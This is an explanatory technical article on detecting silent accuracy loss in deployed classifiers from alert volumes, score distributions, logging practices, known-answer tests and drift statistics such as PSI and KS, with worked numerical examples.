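# Detecting silent degradation in deployed classifiers from scores, alert volumes and trigger patterns

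## What scores and alerts can show when no one reports errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. The simplest kind uses two, positive and negative. For example, it might label a card payment as fraudulent or genuine, or predict whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Developers measure a classifier's accuracy before deployment on cases whose true category they already know. After deployment, the true categories are mostly unknown, so the classifier can get worse for weeks or months without anyone noticing. Its operators can't tell a positive case it missed from a case it correctly labelled negative. A loss of accuracy that produces no error reports is called silent degradation.

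When no one reports errors, operators still have the classifier's scores, its alerts, and the rules or features that trigger them. How much they can infer from these is unsettled. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, tracking inputs and outputs in hospitals may miss a change that matters to patients, while tracking outcomes requires true answers that the hospital may not have. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) described best practices, validated methods and common terminology as nascent in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They listed detecting drift (change over time in data or performance) among the open problems.

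### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A classifier gives each case a score, which is higher the more likely the case is to be positive. The operator sets a threshold, and every case that scores at or above it raises an alert.

A hypothetical classifier scores 100,000 cases a day. The prevalence, or share of cases that are truly positive, is 1%, so each day brings 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives. Scores fall into low, middle and high bands, and the threshold is at the bottom of the high band. The low, middle and high bands contain 10%, 10% and 80% of the positives, and 90%, 8% and 2% of the negatives, respectively.

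| Score band | Positives | Negatives | All cases | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 100 | 7,920 | 8,020 | 1.2% |
| High (raises an alert) | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 | 28.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The operator of this classifier sees only the "All cases" column. There are 2,780 alerts a day, and the alert rate (alerts divided by cases scored) is 2.78%. A busier day raises the count but, other things being equal, does not change the rate.

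Four quantities describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that raise an alert, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that raise an alert, here 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are actual positives, here 800 of 2,780, or about 29%. Missed cases are the actual positives that score below the threshold, here 200 a day.

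Precision and the false positive rate are easier to learn than sensitivity. An operator who investigates every alert knows the precision. The operator can also estimate the false positive rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of all cases, since nearly all cases are negative when positives are rare. Here, 1,980 false alerts among 100,000 cases gives 1.98%, close to the true rate of 2%. Investigating alerts can't reveal the sensitivity, because it also depends on the 200 positive cases that raised no alert.

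Some classifiers produce scores that people can read as probabilities. Calibration is how closely these scores match the observed frequency of positives. If a thousand cases each score 0.30, about 300 of them should turn out positive. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, several of them employees of the monitoring firm NannyML, write the calibrated value of a score *s* as P(y = 1 | f(x) = s) in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2024). This is the probability that a case is positive given that the classifier f has scored it *s*, and it depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. If positives in the invented example became half as common and nothing else changed, the share of positives in the high band would drop from 29% to about 17%, and scores that used to be right would be too high. Checking for this takes some labelled cases, though a small sample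 can help a lot.

### Why errors go unreported

Labels, the true categories of cases once somebody has established them, often come late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud system. The card issuer had blocked 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but took a week to ten days to block the large majority. This is fast compared with other fields. Lenders, for example, have to wait for a loan to run to learn whether the borrower defaults.

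Many labels never arrive because people investigate only what the classifier has flagged. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how this works at a payment company. The classifier scores each authorised payment, the riskiest ones raise alerts, and investigators phone the cardholders to ask whether the payment was theirs. They can check only a few alerts a day. Every other payment stays unlabelled until a cardholder disputes it. If enough days pass without a dispute, the company assumes the payment was genuine and adds it to the data for retraining. If both the classifier and the cardholder miss a fraud, the company therefore records it as a genuine payment that the classifier handled correctly.

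Researchers call such labels selective. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines the problem as one in which a prior decision determines whether an outcome becomes available, and traces it in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. In 1983, Begg and Greenes described a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, which is the distortion that arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation among the affected fields.

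In the invented example, suppose investigators check all 2,780 alerts and nothing else. They find 800 positives, all of which raised an alert, so they calculate a sensitivity of 100%, and would do so even if the true figure were 40%. Selection can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a hospital model whose alerts influenced which labels later existed. On the labels that remained, the model's ability to separate positives from negatives appeared to drop by up to 20%, which the paper suggests might lead an uninformed team to scrap a sound model.

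An alert can also change the outcome that later serves as its label. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon develop dangerously low blood pressure. If clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, use this example to describe a model that becomes a victim of its own success. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call the cause a confounding medical intervention. They point out that looking only at untreated patients does not solve the problem, because those are disproportionately the patients whom the model rated as low risk.

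The effect can be large. If action on the invented classifier's alerts prevented the outcome in half of its 800 true positives, an evaluator would count 400 confirmed alerts out of 2,780 and calculate a precision of 14%, half the real value. Measured sensitivity would be 400 out of 600, or 67%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran simulations in which the model never changed but clinicians acted on it more and more often. When the probability of intervention had risen by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. In a real hospital, the size of the error depends on how often staff act and how well the treatment works, both of which were set by hand in the simulations. It is less doubtful that effective intervention lowers measured performance, and *When accurate prediction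 models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* even says that worse measured discrimination after deployment may indicate that the model did some good.

Acting on a prediction can also hide its errors. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that puts a transplant patient's chance of survival below 10%, so doctors withhold a machine that would have oxygenated the patient's blood. The patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

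### What can change

A change in a classifier's output may come from the cases, the people behind them or the classifier itself. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives the literature's precise definitions of two kinds of change in the cases, in terms of inputs X and true categories Y.

In a prevalence shift, which most papers call label shift, positives become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. Formally, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, after police arrest a gang, fraudulent payments might become half as frequent, with the remaining ones resembling the old ones.

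In an input shift, usually called covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, but the chance of being positive given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, if a hospital postpones its planned operations, its average patient will be sicker, but a patient with a given pulse and temperature will be as likely to develop sepsis as before. Covariate shift often changes the prevalence too, since sicker patients develop sepsis more often, so a change in the number of positives is not enough to show a prevalence shift in the strict sense.

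Behavioural change means that the people behind the cases act differently, so positives or negatives no longer look as they did. For example, fraudsters who notice that large purchases get blocked start making small ones. Customers also change their habits for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count both as concept drift.

A system change alters the classifier, its threshold or its data feed so that the same case gets a different result. For example, a software update might start sending amounts in cents when the classifier expects euros. Many system changes are deliberate and routine. In the company that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators regularly add and remove rules, and the classifier is usually retrained at the end of each day.

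Not all of these changes are harmful. Amoukou and colleagues separate harmful shifts, which raise the classifier's error, from benign ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) treats telling them apart as the central difficulty of monitoring. Whether a shift is harmful can also depend on which measure of error is used. A pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity and the false positive rate unchanged but lowers precision when positives become rarer.

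### The alert-rate identity

One equation connects what the operator sees to what the operator wants to know. Suppose the classifier scores N cases. The number of positives among them is N × prevalence, and a share of these equal to the sensitivity raise alerts. The number of negatives is N × (1 − prevalence), and a share of these equal to the false positive rate raise alerts. Every alert comes from one group or the other, so adding the two and dividing by N gives

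alert rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

For the invented classifier, this is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.008 + 0.0198 = 0.0278. The identity follows from counting, so it holds for any classifier, however it has changed.

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It equals prevalence × sensitivity divided by the overall alert rate, which is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) used this formula to compare two detectors of AI-generated images at a prevalence of 1%. A single detector had a precision of 0.57. An ensemble that pooled several detectors had a precision of 0.13, so nearly nine in ten of its alerts would have been false, because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

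When positives are rare, the alert count depends mostly on the negatives. In the invented example, a change of one percentage point in sensitivity moves the count by 10 alerts a day, while the same change in the false positive rate moves it by 990. A classifier can raise many alerts and still be poor at finding positives. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system in use at hundreds of US hospitals, in which the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

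### One fall in alerts, three explanations

Suppose the invented classifier's alerts fall from 2,780 to 2,380 a day while the number of cases stays at 100,000, so the alert rate falls to 2.38%. A change in any one of the three unknowns on the right-hand side of the identity can alone account for the fall.

If only sensitivity changed, 1,980 of the 2,380 alerts are still false and the other 400 are true. There are 1,000 positives, so sensitivity has halved to 40%. If only prevalence changed, it must satisfy 0.80 × prevalence + 0.02 × (1 − prevalence) = 0.0238, which gives about 0.49%. If only the false positive rate changed, 800 alerts are still true and the other 1,580 are false. There are 99,000 negatives, so the false positive rate is about 1.6%.

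| Situation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 80% | 2% | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 | 200 |
| Sensitivity halved | 1% | 40% | 2% | 400 | 1,980 | 2,380 | 600 |
| Fewer positives | 0.49% | 80% | 2% | 390 | 1,990 | 2,380 | 97 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1% | 80% | 1.6% | 800 | 1,580 | 2,380 | 200 |
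| Sensitivity halved, more false alarms | 1% | 40% | 2.4% | 400 | 2,380 | 2,780 | 600 |

The alert count fits all three explanations equally well, but their consequences for the operator are very different. Missed cases have tripled if the classifier lost half its sensitivity, halved if positives became half as common, and stayed the same if false alarms fell, in which case investigators also waste less time. Mixtures of the three fit too. Investigating every alert would identify only the drop in false alarms, because 800 alerts would still prove true. The other two explanations would yield 400 and 390 confirmed positives, which are too close to tell apart in practice. Separating them takes evidence from outside the alerts, such as a rerun of known-answer inputs, a fixed set of cases with recorded scores and correct labels.

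In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled surgeries had left the hospitals with sicker patients, which could explain the larger share. The model could also have been giving false alerts because COVID-19 was new to it. The study did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and its counts are compatible with either explanation.

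Alert volume can also stay the same while a classifier gets worse. In the last row of the table, sensitivity halves and the false positive rate rises to about 2.4%, but the count stays at 2,780. The number of cases in each score band can stay the same too. Suppose 400 positives drop from the high band to the middle one while 400 negatives rise from the middle band to the high one. The bands still hold 89,200, 8,020 and 2,780 cases, as on the first day, but the classifier now misses 600 positives a day instead of 200.

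Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a general result about what a classifier's records can show while labels are missing. Suppose a bank automates some decisions based on everything it has observed: inputs, scores, audit choices and all labels that have arrived so far. If nothing restricts how the missing labels will turn out, the automated decisions still awaiting labels could all be right or all be wrong, and the bank's record would be the same. The proof fills in the missing labels one way and then the other. Any statement about the current error rate therefore rests partly on an assumption that the scores cannot supply. Knowing what kind of shift has occurred can be enough to fill this gap. Deng instead assumes a limit, set before anyone looks at the audit results, on how fast the error rate may have changed since the audited cases came in.

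## What to record before anything goes wrong

When the invented classifier's alerts fall from 2,780 to 2,380 a day, the operator may be able to distinguish between the possible causes only with data collected before the drop. A score discarded in March is hard to recover in June because the model, the customer's history and the data feed may all have changed.

### A record for every case

The basic record is one row per case, with a time and an identifier so that late labels can still be matched to their cases. Each additional field provides information that can't be recovered from the rest of the record.

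| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every score, including those below the threshold | Did cases slip under the threshold, or did they stop arriving? |
| Cases received and cases scored | Did some cases never reach the classifier? |
| Model version, threshold and other settings | Did the change begin with a release? |
| Trigger | Does one rule or input feature account for the change? |
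| Missing or defaulted input fields | Did the cases change, or only the data about them? |
| Group label, such as region or customer | Is this a small change everywhere or a large one in one place? |

Teams that store only alerts lose the first of these. If 400 of the invented classifier's cases slide from the high band to the middle one, the middle band grows from 8,020 to 8,420. If positives become about half as common instead, it holds about 8,010. Either way, the team sees 2,380 alerts. Even with the low scores, the team can't tell whether the 400 cases are positives or former false alarms. If 400 positives fall to the low band instead, the low, middle and high bands hold 89,600, 8,020 and 2,380 cases, each within ten of the count that fewer positives would produce.

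Counting cases only after scoring can make a fault look like a day with fewer cases. Suppose a broken feed loses about 14,400 of the 100,000 daily cases before they reach the classifier. Alerts fall to 2,380 a day and the alert rate stays at 2.78%, but about 144 positives a day are never scored.

The version field should cover more than the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a deployed configuration depends on, including feature definitions and data transformations. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a caching bug and a new instruction in the system prompt. None of these changed the model itself, so a log of model versions would not have shown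 them. Each also reached a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, which is a reason to store the configuration with each case rather than once a day. The trigger rules should be stored with each case too, because investigators keep adding and removing them.

Missing fields matter because a default value can look like real data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening might drop because people listen less, which makes them likelier to leave, or because a database lookup fails and the system fills in zeros regardless of how much people listened. They simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) with a method that assumes the subscribers changed. The estimate was off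 by 0.01 when the subscribers had changed and by 0.16 when the lookup had failed. An estimate that assumed no change at all would have been off by only 0.09 in the second case.

The remedy is to log whether a field was missing before a default replaced it, whether each lookup succeeded, and how old the data was. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a related rule that engineers must represent missing values consistently and may not hide them with placeholder constants.

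Group labels make it easier to see a fault that affects only part of the traffic. If the invented classifier served ten equal regions and one stopped producing alerts, the total would fall by only 10%, to 2,502, but that region's count would fall to zero. The label should include the technical route each request took as well as the customer's region. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and later 16% in the worst hour. Some users got poor answers while others noticed nothing, and user reports seemed to contradict each other.

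Full inputs are the most useful record for diagnosis, but also the most sensitive. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes keeping enough to replay any flagged request on a reference system, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Scores, versions and missing-field flags usually reveal less about a person than full inputs do, so an operator may be able to keep them longer.

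### Choosing a reference period

A reference period should be a time when the classifier worked acceptably. An operator can confirm this only once labels have arrived, so the last few weeks are often too recent to use.

A fixed reference stays the same until someone resets it. A sliding reference moves forward in time, as when you compare each week with the one before. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, finds that most detection methods use sliding windows. These windows adapt to ordinary change, but slow decline also becomes part of the reference, which makes it harder to detect.

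Suppose the invented classifier loses one percentage point of sensitivity a week, so daily alerts fall by 10 each week. If cases arrive independently, chance alone typically makes two weekly averages differ by about 28 alerts a day. Comparing each week with the last therefore shows nothing unusual, even after 40 weeks, when sensitivity has halved and daily alerts have fallen by 400. The gap from a fixed reference week, however, is more than twice the chance variation by the sixth week.

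Fixed references become outdated, however. If prevalence settles at 1.2% for ordinary reasons, the invented classifier raises 2,936 alerts a day even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Every comparison with the old figure of 2,780 then shows an excess of nearly 6%, which staff learn to ignore.

Another drawback of sliding references is that the comparison can change because unusual data has entered or left the reference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used a fixed reference on data from the online retailer Trendyol, partly because any change must then come from the current data, and partly because it needed much less computing. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes.

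A seasonally matched reference compares each period with similar earlier ones, such as this Monday with earlier Mondays or 3 a.m. with 3 a.m. This prevents a false alarm every Sunday just because Sunday customers differ from weekday ones. It also leaves less data for comparison, since four Mondays take a month to collect and a public holiday may have no good match. If the matched days keep moving forward, slow decline enters the reference and becomes harder to detect, as with any sliding reference.

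It makes sense to keep both a fixed and a sliding reference, each matched by weekday or hour if traffic follows a weekly or daily cycle. A difference from the fixed reference alone suggests a slow or old change, while a difference from both suggests a recent one.

### When a new version goes live

A new version of a classifier often distributes its scores differently, so comparing them with the old reference shows a large difference from the first day. This expected difference can hide an unplanned change. The new version therefore needs its own reference, built only from its scores. A reference period that spans the release would mix scores from both versions. According to the concept drift survey, a badly chosen split can make a change undetectable in severe cases, though theoretical work it cites suggests this is rare.

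The old reference is still worth keeping. If four releases each lowered sensitivity by two points and each replaced the reference with a new one, no comparison would reveal the total loss of eight points. The share of missing fields and the results on known-answer inputs can still be compared across releases, even if the scores cannot.

The cleanest way to build the new reference is to have both versions score the same cases before the switch. Suppose the old version of the invented classifier raises 2,780 alerts and the new one raises 3,100 on the same 100,000 cases. The extra 320 come from the release, and 3,100 becomes the new baseline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic shifts during a before-and-after comparison, and that the drift a new version responds to may also have corrupted that version. Scoring the same cases removes the effect of shifting traffic,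 but it doesn't protect against a new version that learned from bad data.

Some systems change too often for anyone to collect a month of scores for each version. Uber, for example, retrains many of its models daily or weekly. For such systems, references for the inputs and a stable set of inputs with known answers are more useful.

### Known-answer inputs

Known-answer inputs are the most direct test of whether the system itself has changed. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in their results must come from something between the input and the output.

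The first step is to choose the cases. The operator has to pick positives deliberately, because a random sample of 500 of the invented classifier's cases would contain about five. The set should also cover the main groups and triggers, and include cases with missing fields. Someone needs to confirm the labels independently. The set should stay out of the training data, since a model trained on these cases may keep getting them right as it gets worse on others.

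Some cases should score near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a drop of 0.02 turns a score of 0.51 into a missed alert, while a case at 0.95 still triggers one. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found the same principle in language models, which pick each word or word fragment from a ranked list. When the top two candidates are nearly tied and the model runs at its least random setting, a tiny internal change can alter which one it picks. They looked for such inputs on commercial services and sampled each one 50 times as a reference. They then sent three requests per input each day to 53 services for 23 days, and counted a change only if the results differed for at least four days after at least four stable days. They found eight changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one, in which the provider had swapped in a different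 model. The method detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

The next step is to store the score of every case, not just the total number correct. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) tested commercial classifiers on the same labelled datasets at different times. Accuracy moved by more than 1% in about a third of the 36 combinations of service and dataset, and once by more than 20%. Accuracy can also hide changes, because updates often correct some errors and introduce others. *HAPI* (2022) found that a Microsoft service for recognising facial emotions changed 3% of its predictions on one dataset while its accuracy hardly moved. Counting missed positives and false alarms separately reveals more, and stored scores also show movements too small to alter any decision.

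The operator then sends the set through the whole live path on a schedule, because calling the model directly would skip the feeds, lookups and routing where many faults arise. In the 2025 incidents, Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, and the company decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Repeated runs also help catch intermittent faults. With one bug, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a set of 100 inputs sent once would have had only a 55% chance of including a misrouted request, assuming independent routing.

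If the classifier uses a customer's purchases over the last 30 days, a stored case sent through the live path will score differently next month because its history has aged. The operator can maintain test accounts with a controlled history or use a frozen copy of the history, but with a frozen copy the test no longer covers the step that computes the history.

Finally, the operator sets a tolerance, which is how much the score for the same input may vary before it counts as a change. If the classifier is deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical scores, any difference shows a change. Many large models are not deterministic. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent one fixed input every hour to 189 live services for more than four months. Even identical requests like these can return slightly different probabilities, because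 other requests processed at the same time affect the arithmetic and successive requests may run on different hardware.

A permutation test can help show whether a classifier's results have changed between two periods. The tester sends the same input several times in each period and measures the difference between the average results. The tester then uses a program to pool all the results, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and count how often the groups differ by at least as much. If they rarely do, chance is a poor explanation for the original difference. The cut-off has to allow for how often the test runs. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate produces an average of 1.2 false alarms a day, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about one every fourteen months.

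Passing the test proves that the system still treats these cases as it did before, but not that today's cases resemble them. If fraudsters switch from large purchases to small ones, the stored frauds will still score high while the invented classifier's sensitivity on real traffic falls to 40%. A pass is also little evidence against faults that the stored cases don't trigger. One of the Claude Code bugs affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that always starts a new session would not trigger it.

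### Running an old version in parallel

In a parallel run, or shadow deployment, a second version scores live cases without acting on them. Keeping the old version running this way after a release helps show whether the release or a change in traffic altered the alert volume. If the example classifier's new version raises 2,380 alerts and the old one still raises 2,780 on the same cases, the release caused the drop. If both counts have fallen by similar amounts, the cause is more likely to be a change in the cases or in a data feed that both versions share.

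Published engineering accounts mostly describe the reverse, running a new candidate beside the live model before release. Uber reports doing this in more than 75% of its critical online applications. It also says faults that used to persist for days are now found within hours, but it attributes this improvement to a wider set of checks and publishes no measurements. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes a service that can compare a changed model, a changed software container or a different machine with the live version.

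*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI agents first in isolation and then in parallel with live operation. Per run, the parallel stage caught 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from policy that isolated testing had missed. This supports testing under live conditions, though the faults were in agents, not classifiers. Evidence on whether it helps to keep the old version running after a release is harder to find, and the case for it rests mainly on the argument that both versions can then be compared on identical traffic.

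Running the old version alongside the new one requires the old feature definitions and transformations as well as the saved model file. It also takes computing power, although a random tenth of the traffic may be enough, since both versions would still score every case in that sample. When the two versions disagree, either could be wrong. Cases that only the old version flags are good candidates for investigation, because nobody would otherwise label them.

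### Injected test events

An injected test event is an artificial case that should raise an alert. The operator enters it at the start of the pipeline and checks whether the alert reaches someone at the end. Known-answer inputs can serve as test events if the operator also checks what happens after they are scored.

Hutelmyer (2022), in *Synthetics*, describes the procedure at the retailer Target, where security staff use rules to spot suspicious activity. A scheduled program submits an artificial log entry that matches a rule. A tag on the entry lets the alerting system keep it away from analysts or send it down a separate channel. The test passes if the expected alert arrives within a time limit. It can catch a renamed field, a rule that never worked, or a broken link between the detector and the system where staff read alerts. Upstream code changes have also broken hospital alerts. However,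 an entry sent down a separate channel does not test the usual one.

Datadog Security Labs documents a similar practice. It treats the whole pipeline as a black box, reproduces an attack, checks that an alert appears and then closes the alert. Google Cloud's *Verify data ingestion with test rules* has customers perform a harmless action, such as creating and deleting a group of servers, and check that a named test rule fired. These sources describe how the practice works but do not measure how many faults it finds or how early.

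*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) tested the quality checks of an automated software-development system with deliberately bad inputs. Over 163 rounds, the checks caught every obvious fake, such as an event about something that does not exist. At first they caught only 33% of subtler cases, such as real but outdated events, and 67% of cases that mixed accurate data with false conclusions. Detection of outdated events rose to 100% after developers added new checks, perhaps partly because they built the checks for those very examples. A system can therefore pass a daily test made up of easy events and still miss harder cases. The project also simulated time-outs and incomplete data from its suppliers, which tests how a system behaves when a feed fails.

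Test events need to be counted separately from ordinary ones. For the hypothetical classifier, one test event an hour adds 24 alerts a day, enough to hide a 2.4 percentage point drop in sensitivity.

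## Testing whether the score distribution has moved

An operator who has kept every score can compare the scores from two periods. The standard measures reduce this comparison to a single number, which is easy to misread. A classifier with rare positives can lose half its sensitivity while the number barely moves. A harmless change can also push the number well past its limit.

### Five measures of difference

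For every possible score, the operator finds the share of cases that scored at or below it in the reference period and the share that do now. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between these two shares. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With n cases in one period and m in the other, chance alone produces a distance above 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level uses that threshold as its critical value. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the KS distance to filters that screen for unsafe content, comparing a sliding window of recent scores with a fixed reference.

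The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure in credit scoring. The operator sorts scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases in the reference period, q, with its share now, p. Adding up the bands gives

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q).

Because of the logarithm, the index depends on the relative change in each band's share as well as the absolute change. A band that shrinks from 2% of cases to 1% adds 0.0069 to the index, about 34 times as much as a band that shrinks from 50% to 49%. If a band is empty in one of the periods, the index is infinite.

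The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each period with the average of the two, r = (p + q) / 2. It equals ½ Σ p × ln(p / r) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / r), and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) show in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* that it is about one-eighth of the PSI for small changes, so the two measures rarely lead to different conclusions with large samples. In their simulations with only 200 cases in each period, the Jensen–Shannon divergence had a false alarm rate of 4.3%, against up to 6.1% for the PSI, but it also detected fewer of the real changes (27% against 32%). *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) objects to the PSI because a single small band can dominate it and cause false alarms. That sensitivity may be an advantage for a classifier whose alerts all fall in one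 small band.

The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far scores have moved. It is the average distance each score would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If 400 of 100,000 cases drop from 0.9 to 0.1, the distance is 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.0032. The KS distance would be 0.004 whether they dropped to 0.1 or to 0.4. However, the Wasserstein distance would also be 0.0032 if every score dropped by 0.0032, which would probably matter much less. How much the distance varies by chance depends on the shape of the score distribution, so there is no general table of critical values, and operators can use a permutation test instead.

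The last method is to train a second classifier, often called a domain classifier, to tell old cases from new ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, split each period's cases in half, trained the domain classifier on one half and tested it on the other. If its test accuracy is significantly better than chance, the periods differ. The domain classifier can use inputs as well as scores, and the cases it most confidently assigns to the new period help show what has changed.

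### The 0.1 and 0.25 conventions

Credit analysts usually interpret the PSI by a rule of thumb under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes this rule to Lewis, who wrote an introduction to credit scoring. But *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, starts significant change at 0.2.

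*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) argues that these limits have no theoretical justification, because the error rates they produce depend on the number of bands and cases. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of (number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two samples. With ten bands and 50 new cases against a very large reference, that average is 0.18, already a "small change". With 100,000 cases in each period it is 0.00018, so a PSI of 0.05 would be almost 300 times the average from chance and would still count as no change.

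Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows that PSI raises false alarms when batches are small. He drew daily batches from a census dataset for a simulated month in which nothing changed, and set the PSI alarm at 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 150 it went off on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than 2, and with 250 or more, on almost none.

A better rule accounts for sample size. The operator multiplies the PSI by nm / (n + m) and compares the result with the chi-square distribution, which describes how large such a total gets by chance. Ba credits this rule to Yurdakul and Naranjo. A common mistake is to multiply by m alone, which is right only if the reference is so large that its shares are practically exact. With five bands and equal numbers of cases in both periods, this mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

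The chi-square table is unreliable if any band is nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases per band, and preferably ten. Simulation is an alternative that works with sparse bands. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw many random samples from the reference shares, each as large as the new sample, and calculate the PSI of each one. They use the value that only 5% of these PSIs exceed as the critical value.

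### A change confined to the alerts

The invented classifier illustrates how these measures behave when positives are rare. Suppose its sensitivity halves because 400 positives a day move from the high band to the low one. The operator compares one day of 100,000 cases from before the change with one from after it. The low band's share of cases rises from 89.20% to 89.60%, the high band's falls from 2.78% to 2.38%, and the middle band's stays at 8.02%.

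| Test | Result | Limit | Detects the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, rule of thumb | 0.0006 | 0.1 | No |
| KS distance | 0.004 | 0.006 | No |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | 50.2% at best | 50.3% | No |
| PSI, chi-square test on three bands | 32 | 5.99 | Yes |
| Share of cases above the threshold (z) | 5.6 | 1.96 | Yes |

These figures leave out the random differences between any two days, which would sometimes push a result over its limit or pull it back.

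The low band adds 0.00002 to the PSI, the middle band nothing and the high band 0.00062. By the rule of thumb, the score distribution has not moved. If the missing alerts all moved to the low band, alerts could fall from 2,780 a day to about 70 before the PSI reached 0.1.

The KS distance can't exceed 0.004, because only 400 of the 100,000 cases have moved. With a single new day of data, the critical value stays above about 0.0043 however long the reference period is. Comparing three new days with three reference days lowers it to 0.0035, so the test can detect the shift if the operator can wait for the extra data.

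The domain classifier has the same limit. If only 0.4% of cases differ between the periods, even a perfect classifier gets only half of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 50.2%. With 100,000 test cases, that is within the range of chance. Giving the classifier every input doesn't raise its maximum accuracy if those 400 cases are all that changed, although they may still stand out among its most confident predictions.

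The simplest test uses only whether each case scored above the threshold. The share above it fell by 0.4 percentage points between the two days. If cases are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.071 points, so the drop is 5.6 standard errors (the z value). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million comparisons.

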